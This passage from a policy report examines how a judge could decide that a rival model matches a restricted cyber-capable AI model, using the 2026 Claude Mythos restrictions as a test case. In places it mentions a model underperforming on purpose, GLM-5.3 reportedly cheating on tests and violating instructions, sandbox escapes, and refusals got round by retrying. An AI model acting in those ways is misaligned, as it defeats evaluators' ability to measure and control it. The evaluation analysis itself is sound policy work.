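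The 20% is a guess. Singh found that compressed models typically differed from their originals on about 12% of items, and models from different companies probably differ more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even though they were better on average. A judge could run a small pilot to estimate the figure before choosing the number of tasks.

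In the 70-task example, pairing would have narrowed the 95% interval to about −13 to +8 points if the rival had solved six tasks that M failed and M had solved eight that the rival failed. The one-sided limit would have been about −12, still outside a 10-point margin.

Repeated attempts also help, but less than the number of results suggests. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks produce 350 results, but Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that attempts at the same task are not independent. If task difficulty is spread evenly, his formula implies that these 350 results are about as informative as single attempts at 150 tasks. Results on related tasks are not independent either. All 41 ExploitBench flaws are in one program, so a model that knows that program well could do well on all of them.

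Small tests can make the usual error bars misleading. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows this with a short mathematics test on which the error bars sometimes shrank to zero. In CAISI's report, GPT-5.5 solved every problem on a 30-problem mathematics test, and its score appears as 100.0% with an error of 0.0, even though it might have missed a problem on a longer test. The usual error bars are much more accurate for results near 50% on 70 tasks, but a judge should still use methods designed for small samples.

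A very large test can detect a real difference between models that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' performance on Korean and English puzzles with an equivalence margin of 10 points. For 4 of 12 models, a conventional test found a significant difference between the languages, but the gap was never more than 4.8 points, which is within that margin. A developer shouldn't be able to keep a restriction in place by running so many tasks that a one-point gap becomes significant.

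### How generic drugs are judged equivalent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used equivalence tests for generic drugs for decades. The legal test is whether the rate and extent of the generic's absorption show a "significant difference" from the original's. In practice, the FDA requires more than a failure to find a difference. Under the usual standard, described in its older statistical guidance, *Guidance for Industry*, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' average absorption should lie between 80% and 125%. A small, noisy study tends to fail because its interval is wide.

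Several features of the FDA's bioequivalence procedure would suit AI models. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) generally recommends that each volunteer take both drugs in random order, which is like giving both models the same tasks. The FDA also chooses the reference product, so an applicant can't pick an easy one. Applicants must submit all their studies of the product, including the failed ones.

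The rule on failed studies would matter a lot for a parity trigger. A rival that is worse than M by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If ten such models each take a test, or one model takes ten independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A judge who saw only the successful test would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence. The rule should limit retesting or require stronger evidence each time.

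The FDA's 80% limit shouldn't simply be applied to AI models. On CyberGym, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83, so Opus 4.6 reached about 81% of Mythos Preview's score. Ignoring testing error, that falls just inside the limit, even though Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6 to the public and withholding Mythos Preview. The limit works for drugs partly because the generic contains the same active ingredient. If the same amount reaches the blood at the same speed, doctors have good reason to expect the same effect. Two AI models have no common ingredient, so equal scores on one set of tasks are weaker evidence that they will perform equally well on others.

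*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends setting the margin before seeing the data and tying it to something substantive. For a restricted model, one option is to base the margin on the gap between M and the best model that its developer already sells to everyone. On CyberGym that gap was 0.16. A margin of half the gap, 0.08, would require a rival to make at least half of the advance that led to the restriction. Half is somewhat arbitrary, and a more dangerous capability might justify a quarter. But the margin would still be tied to the reason for the restriction, and nobody could choose it after learning how the rival had done.

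AI researchers do not yet commonly state a numerical margin in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with such a margin.

### Token budgets and scaffolds

A rule for comparing models must also set how many tokens each model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 short hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. AISI, whose researchers led that study, found that no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported a similar finding by Lyptus Research. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when given two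 million tokens, and 10.5 hours when given ten million.

A small token budget is particularly risky for a parity trigger because it can make a weaker model look equal. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens, so M and an older or weaker rival may perform similarly at 2.5 million tokens but very differently at 50 million. If the judge tests only at the lower budget, the restriction could end too soon. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. A drafter could require parity at several budgets, including one large enough that M has nearly stopped improving. AISI's check of GLM-5.2 is reassuring because it used 50 million tokens.

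The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work in many steps, can matter even more. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes two cases in which researchers improved on published results. In the first, a team spent five weeks on elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) and reached a 92% success rate on a set of hacking tasks where another team had reported 40%. In the second, changes to the scaffold raised the success rate on a test involving a common kind of memory error from 5% to 100%.

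Minor testing choices can move a score by more than a reasonable margin for calling two models equal. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommended. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the program that extracted answers from a model's output raised its measured accuracy from 23% to 57%, although the output was identical. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, while the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24%.

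Using the same scaffold for both models removes one source of bias. CAISI and McFadyen and colleagues both did this with a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. But the common scaffold may happen to suit one model better. M's developer may also have spent months building a better one, and misusers of the open-weight model may have built their own. The judge could test both models with a common scaffold, give each model's supporters a fixed period to submit something better, and then compare each model's best result under the same token limits. This guards against weak elicitation by the testers, but not against a model that underperforms on purpose.

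### Cost per success

A comparison at equal token budgets may not be equal in any way that matters to a criminal, because token prices differ between models. At the prices in AISI's report, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, a criminal could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or more than 7 billion from V4-Pro.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. They also leave out the harder tasks, on which a cheap model might use far more tokens or fail altogether.

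When success is less certain, the useful figure is the average cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. Suppose M succeeds 80% of the time at $10 per attempt, and a rival succeeds 20% of the time at $2. A success costs $12.50 on average with M and $10 with the rival, so someone who can keep trying pays less per success with the rival, even though M's score is four times as high.

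That is only true if the person can tell when an attempt has worked and failures do no damage. It may hold for searching source code on one's own computer, but it's less likely to hold for breaking into a company's network, where each failure may alert the defenders. A rule could compare models by cost per success at finding flaws and writing exploits, where users can often check the result themselves, and by success rate within a few attempts at live intrusions. A judge would want figures for both models like Epoch AI's October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

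### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the version a developer publishes may not be the most capable version in use. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that someone with modest computing power could improve a hacking agent in at least five ways without help from a stronger model. A test of only the published weights could therefore miss that misusers have already brought the model up to parity.

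The simplest solution is to count any published version of the model, whoever retrained it. The judge might also retrain the model, up to a limit stated in advance, such as what a small criminal group could afford. Without a limit, a well-funded judge could turn a mediocre model into an excellent hacking tool and then claim that the public already had one. Even with a limit, the result would show only what misusers could do, so it deserves less weight than a retrained model people can already download.

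Refusals can distort the comparison in a similar way. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got round this. CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure their full ability, but it left every model's trained refusals in place, including GLM-5.2's. This was reasonable for a general assessment, but for a trigger, the judge should probably test M as vetted users receive it, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and a closed comparator with its safeguards on.

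The judge also has to decide which version of the weights to test. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users, and confirmed that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. Someone with enough hardware could run the full version. If compression lowered the score by a few points, it could change the result of a close comparison.

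### Whether parity in one skill frees others

AISI warned that its results for hacking couldn't support conclusions about other capabilities, so a rival that matches M at hacking shouldn't end a restriction on help with biology. Two models can also be equal on one hacking test and not on another. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher than Mythos Preview, and CAISI's standard errors are small enough that GPT-5.5 would pass a parity test with a 10-point margin. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 was more than 16 points behind and would clearly fail that test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported a similar split for GLM-5.3, which was level with Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them.

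A developer could lift the restriction one skill at a time. For example, it could stop requiring vetting for finding flaws once a rival matched M at that skill, while still restricting exploit development. This is the most precise approach, but it works only if the developer can separate the two kinds of request. Anthropic's scan-only arrangement for Claude Security customers suggests this is sometimes possible.

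If the developer can't separate the tests, the rule has to specify how to combine their results, because this affects the chance of a mistake. Suppose there are three tests with independent results, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding parity and an 80% chance of recognizing it. If passing any one test is enough, a rival at the margin on all three has a 14% chance of ending the restriction. If the rival must pass all three, a truly equal one has only a 51% chance of passing. Raising that to 80% would require about a 93% chance on each test, and so roughly 60% more tasks in each.

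## Would a parity trigger have lifted the restrictions on Claude Mythos in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case because Anthropic restricted it on a known date, for a stated purpose, and rivals soon came close to it. Whether a parity trigger would have ended the restriction depends mostly on the trigger's wording. One that counted any competitor's model could have fired in April, the month the restriction began. One that required an open-weight model with a similar score on one benchmark would probably have fired in July or August. Two stricter triggers would probably not have fired by early December.

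### How access changed

Anthropic began its restricted release of Claude Mythos on April 7 with 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Claude Project Glasswing*. The company tied any wider release of Mythos-class models to better safeguards, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In early June it extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

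On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from limiting access to a handful of organizations to releasing a public version in less than three months. According to Anthropic, a bug bounty on Fable 5's safeguards found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress toward one in a short trial.

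Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's account, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarized, officials worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

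In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the withdrawal in a letter by saying Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Anthropic no longer needed a license to export either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

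The public has had some version of Fable since July 1, but Anthropic still vets users of Mythos. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported the latest release on November 10. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a separate one. More organizations can apply than in April, when Anthropic chose the partners itself. The original Mythos Preview was still limited to Glasswing partners after September 1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on mythos.one, a personal website.

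### Did rivals influence these decisions?

None of the published reasons for loosening access mentions a rival's model. Anthropic justified the June 9 release by its safeguards, and Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments in his letter. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's product page lists the expansion of the Cyber Verification Program without giving a reason.

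Competition from rival models may have influenced officials privately. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the Commerce order. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described officials still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the Chinese model raised questions about how fast China was closing the gap. An official could reasonably have concluded that the order was driving customers away from an American company and achieving less than it had a week before. But the timing is only weak evidence that rivals influenced officials, and all three commitments concern Anthropic's own conduct.

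On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had similarly capable models, and that those models "have now arrived", referring to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. By the reasoning behind parity triggers, Anthropic should then have reconsidered the restriction. Yet six weeks later it released Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations, on the ground that such a capable model could be used for harm as well as good.

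Anthropic could defend its continued vetting because its newer models were stronger than the one it had restricted in April, and Fasano and colleagues thought GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had already significantly increased what malicious actors could do. But Anthropic publicly acknowledged that similar models had arrived and did not treat that as a reason to stop vetting, so a parity trigger would have had to force it to stop.

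### The scores to compare

A rival could meet the trigger by matching Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April, and still be far behind the current one. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, though the tasks may have changed since the earlier tests.

The table lists the most useful public scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, ExploitBench tests whether it can write attacks, and "The Last Ones" tests whether it can carry out a long network intrusion.

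| Model | First available | CyberGym | ExploitBench | "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7, vetted partners | 83% | 57.2% | Some complete runs |
| GPT-5.5 | April, closed | – | 40.7% | 2 complete runs in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, open weights | 77.2% | 24% | Step 11 on average |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June, vetted partners | 83.6% | 76.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | Weights due by July 27 | 80.0% | 32% | Step 17 on average, 1 complete run in 10 |
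| GLM-5.3 | Late August, open weights | 84.5% | 54.4% | – |

The scores come from different testers, so small differences between them mean little. Anthropic reported the CyberGym figure for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for its own model, reports the other CyberGym figures and the ExploitBench figures for GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3. Its GPT-5.6 figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may differ from the version OpenAI's partners received in June.

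### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to match Mythos Preview almost immediately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete "The Last Ones".

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the apparent parity with GPT-5.5 was misleading. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one that Glasswing partners received in April. Some published comparisons used the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. AISI's 68.6% may be an example, since Epoch AI says the comparison changed once AISI tested the April version. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so neither model had much room to pull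 ahead.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but the newer and harder tests also suggest that the April version was ahead of GPT-5.5. The April version also completed a second AISI network attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten.

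GPT-5.6 is a much better candidate. It scores well above Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and slightly above it on CyberGym. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, so criminals could not use it in late June.

### The claim that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos

Some news reports in June said that China had caught up. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could detect vulnerabilities as effectively as Mythos, and attributed this to researchers without naming them or their test. Five days earlier, Axios had mentioned evaluations of GLM-5.2 by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. The claim may come from them, but this is a guess.

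More thorough tests did not show that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Mythos overall. Neither CAISI nor AISI rated GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it near Opus 4.6 overall but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges.

The narrower claim, that GLM-5.2 was as good at finding flaws, is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and it's uncertain how far ahead Mythos Preview ever was at this. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than searching a large program for it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, concluded that Mythos Preview's results contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

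The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits, so the organizations may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. If there had been separate restrictions on finding flaws and writing exploits, the one on finding flaws might have been hard to justify from the beginning.

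### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before then and found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the leading American models. The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

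On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. K3's one success shows that it can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended network from start to finish, but not that it can do so nearly as often as the leading models.

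That comparison used the best American models available in July, so it probably overstates how far K3 trailed Mythos Preview, the April model. The gap is still large on ExploitBench, where K3 scored 32% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. K3 came close only on CyberGym, where it was three points behind.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight candidate for a match with Mythos. Z.ai announced it on August 14 and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. If it counts as a match, open-weight models caught up in less than five months, faster than Anthropic's Logan Graham had predicted.

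Lambert thinks it does count, and Fasano and colleagues agree that both models can build complete exploits on their own. But two models can pass the same threshold and still succeed at quite different rates. KrASIA reported that Z.ai acknowledged GLM-5.3 was better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the comparison point is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so GLM-5.3 does not match Mythos Preview. It would be a near match if Barry counted back from October, when Epoch AI reported the lag.

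The ExploitBench scores are more favorable to GLM-5.3. It is more than 20 points behind Anthropic's June model, which scored 78.0% in Z.ai's table, but less than three points behind CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 are within about three points of CAISI's, so comparing across the two sets seems reasonable.

CAISI's figure of 57.2% for Mythos Preview may be too low. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, but Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CAISI may have tested the early version, or given the model less time or weaker tools. If the April version would have scored 70% under Z.ai's conditions, GLM-5.3 was about 15 points behind it.

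GLM-5.3's scores also need checking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but violated instructions in separate evaluations. Z.ai took precautions against cheating on CyberGym and ExploitBench, such as limiting which websites the model could reach, but a judge would still want to read the transcripts before relying on the results.

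### Four definitions of parity

The dates below assume that the trigger fires as soon as a qualifying model becomes available. In practice, a judge would need weeks or months to test the model.

| Definition of parity | Would it have fired by early December? | When | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any competitor's model | Yes | April on AISI's expert tasks, or about late June on exploit development | GPT-5.5, or GPT-5.6 |
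| Any open-weight model, on one benchmark | Yes, on CyberGym with a five-point margin | Late July, or late August if the rule requires proof | Kimi K3, or GLM-5.3 |
| An open-weight model, on both short and long tasks | Probably not | – | GLM-5.3 came closest |
| Proven use in the field | Probably not | – | – |

The first definition performs badly. It could have ended the restriction in April, after a few weeks of preparation at most, because of a comparison that may have used the wrong version of Mythos Preview. Even in June, when GPT-5.6 provided a much stronger case, the rule would have stopped vetting at one company because another had a vetted model.

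Under the second definition, the date the restriction would have ended depends on small choices, such as the margin. With a five-point margin, a rival model needs to score 78% on CyberGym. GLM-5.2 scored less than a point below that in June, and Kimi K3 passed it in July. With an eight-point margin, GLM-5.2 would have ended the restriction on June 16.

Eight points is half the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's original figures. But Anthropic later raised its figure for Opus 4.6 from 67% to 74%, according to Epoch AI. With the new figure, half the gap is four or five points, and the date moves back to late July. A rule that derives its margin from published scores should specify what happens when a developer corrects one.

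Requiring proof that a rival was within five points of Mythos Preview would also have changed the trigger date. If we treat the 1,507 CyberGym tasks as independent samples, the one-sided upper limit on Kimi K3's gap is about 5.3 points, so we can't quite rule out a gap of more than five. GLM-5.3 would have passed easily in late August. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 might have passed if only measured scores counted, but 41 tasks are too few to prove a gap that small.

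CyberGym is also a poor benchmark to rely on alone. Epoch AI suspects that it is essentially saturated, and that models may gain or lose credit because the instructions don't make clear which flaw they must use. Models are also given a description of the flaw, so success is weak evidence that they can write a complete attack. Kimi K3, for example, passed on CyberGym but never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench.

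The third definition deals with this problem. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 clearly fail it. GLM-5.3 might pass on short tasks. It has succeeded at some multistage attacks, but that doesn't establish that it equals the April model on long tasks, and Z.ai's own description suggests that it doesn't. Testing the two models head-to-head on several simulated networks could change this answer.

Drafters can also make a parity trigger too strict. In April a public tracker, Citizen Hacker, defined parity with Mythos as a match in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity, and dated it from whichever was matched last. Under this definition, the restriction could stay in place after a rival had matched Mythos at hacking, because the rival was worse at graduate-level science questions. A criminal doesn't need a model that can answer those.

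It is hard to say what would satisfy the fourth definition. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) described how GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer. The experiment was realistic and used real software, but the researchers attacked no one. Lambert noted that a criminal would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it.

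Booz Allen listed two real incidents from the summer. One was the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model that no criminal could use. In the other, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. The public account doesn't link those attacks to a particular model, so a judge would have no model to compare with Mythos.

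### What lifting the restriction would have changed

Fable 5's release would arguably have satisfied a trigger that covered only access to the model, and only the April date in the table comes before that release. A trigger that covered the capability would have gone further than Anthropic has even now, so the one-benchmark rule would have made a big difference.

Opening Mythos Preview, the April model, in late July might also have done harm by giving criminals a much better tool than any they could download. The best open-weight model at the time could not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. By late August GLM-5.3 had narrowed the gap considerably, and the case for opening Mythos Preview was much stronger. Waiting the extra month would also have given defenders about 20 weeks to prepare instead of about 16.

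With the eight-point margin, Anthropic would have had to open Mythos Preview to everyone on June 16, just after the Commerce order barred foreigners from the model's successor. The federal order would presumably have overridden a company's promise or a state law. A drafter could have the trigger pause while such an order is in force and require the judge to test for parity again when the order ends.

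The restricted model may also be obsolete by the time the trigger fires. By late August, Glasswing partners had been able to use Mythos 5 for more than two months, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A developer could comply by lifting restrictions on an expensive old model, or could withdraw that model and lift no restrictions at all. To prevent this, the rule could apply to a level of capability instead of a named model. Once GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have to stop vetting users of any model, or any limited version of one, that was no better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2 could stay restricted until a rival matched it too.

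## Who should decide that parity has been reached?

Judging parity fairly requires testing the restricted model without its safeguards, which few organizations besides the developer can do as of late 2026. The best-placed outsiders are two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, but they depend on the developers' consent and the White House's goodwill. The most promising arrangement is probably to have a technical body measure the gap and a separate body decide, by a deadline, whether parity has been reached.

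### Who can test the restricted model

The rival is usually easier to test than the restricted model M, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Refusals kept SaferAI from finishing a hacking benchmark even on Claude Opus 4.7. If an outsider tested M with its safeguards on, refusals could lower its score, and the outsider might wrongly conclude that a much weaker rival had caught up.

CAISI has some of the best access to frontier models. In May 2026 its parent agency, NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*), adding them to a program that already included OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow classified testing, and developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.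 UK AISI advertises over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, they ran the American closed models with their external safeguards disabled.

Neither institute has a right to this access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that developers who participate may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. A developer could stop cooperating if it expected an unwelcome finding.

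A government can also block a judge's access to models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's access may therefore be back to normal, but a British judge of parity could lose it again whenever US policy changed.

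Private evaluators get access by invitation. METR saw confidential company data when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Security firms in Anthropic's vetted program can use Mythos with its cyber safeguards lifted, so one of them could in principle run the comparison, but Anthropic could end that firm's access. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and the company has heavily redacted the report. According to GovAI, Anthropic says broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. GovAI replies that the company could help create such organizations by committing to work with them.

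A drafter could solve much of this by requiring the developer to give the judge access on the day the restriction begins. The judge would record M's scores, keep the transcripts, and could test M again when better scaffolds appeared. This would also settle which version of M counts, which was unclear for Mythos Preview. The judge could test M through the developer's own interface, without holding the weights. This would be safer, since the Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

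### What each judge stands to gain or lose

| Judge | What it can see | Its interest in the result | Likely speed | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The restricted developer | M without safeguards, and any open-weight rival | Direct, in either direction | Days or weeks | Nobody, unless a law or contract allows it |
| A rival | Its own model in full, but M only as customers see it | Direct | Days or weeks | The restricted developer, if a neutral body exists |
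| A government evaluator | Both models, if developers cooperate, and secret intelligence | Political, and fear of blame | Weeks | Users and the developer, if the law allows it |
| An independent testing body | Whatever developers or the government let it see | Future access and funding | Weeks | Either side, to whoever acts on its report |
| A court or panel | Whatever it can order the parties to produce | Little | Months or years for a court, perhaps weeks for a panel | The losing side, to a higher court |

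The developer knows M best, but its interests can distort its judgment in either direction. A company that earns a lot from a restricted tool, or fears blame for misuse, may recognize parity too late, while one that wants to sell the tool widely may declare it too soon. GovAI describes both temptations in Anthropic's earlier safety policy. Crossing a capability threshold would have required costly precautions, so the company had a reason not to declare one crossed. The policy also had an escape clause for when competitors were less careful, and using it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk.

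Rival developers are better suited to providing evidence about parity than to deciding whether it has been reached. A company with a closed model can supply results that nobody else has, but it competes with M's developer for customers, and it normally can't test M with its safeguards removed.

A government evaluator can use intelligence that no private body has. For example, an agency might know that criminals had already switched to an open-weight model, which would help settle whether that model is a real substitute. However, the agency may have its own reasons to favor one result. The June executive order gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it might lose some of that access if more defenders could use M to find flaws.

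A company that disagreed with the NSA's designation couldn't use the order to challenge it in court, because the order creates no legal rights enforceable against the government. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

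But these research centers depend on the Defense Department, which consistently sided with restrictions in the export disputes of the 1980s. A research center whose main sponsor wants restrictions to stay may be no more neutral than one that AI companies pay. Funding from a different department, or from a levy on all the large developers, might be better.

A court has the least stake in the result and can order a reluctant developer to produce evidence. But it would have to rely on experts to run the tests, and a lawsuit could easily outlast M's useful life. A standing panel with technical members could be much faster. Courts seem better suited to hearing appeals about whether whoever is responsible for deciding parity followed the rule and met the deadline.

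### Signs of political pressure

CAISI got a new director in April, who lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

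*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that two former officials said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the center might alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

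There were also signs of pressure on what CAISI published. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. CAISI still published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction may at first have covered only American models. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. In August, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. That story concerned the Census Bureau, but CAISI's staff may have lost the same protection.

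None of these reports describes anyone changing a test result. It's also hard to predict which way an administration would push a decision about parity. It might dislike an official finding that a Chinese model equals an American one, or it might welcome the finding as a reason to let American companies sell more. The Trump administration already has a stake in who gets access. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

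Publishing how a finding was reached would be the most useful protection, because outsiders could then check it for bias in either direction. The recent trend is toward secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government still hadn't released the testing framework it finalized in August. Whoever judges parity has good reason to keep the test questions private, but not the margin, the method or the scores.

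### Lifting too early and lifting too late

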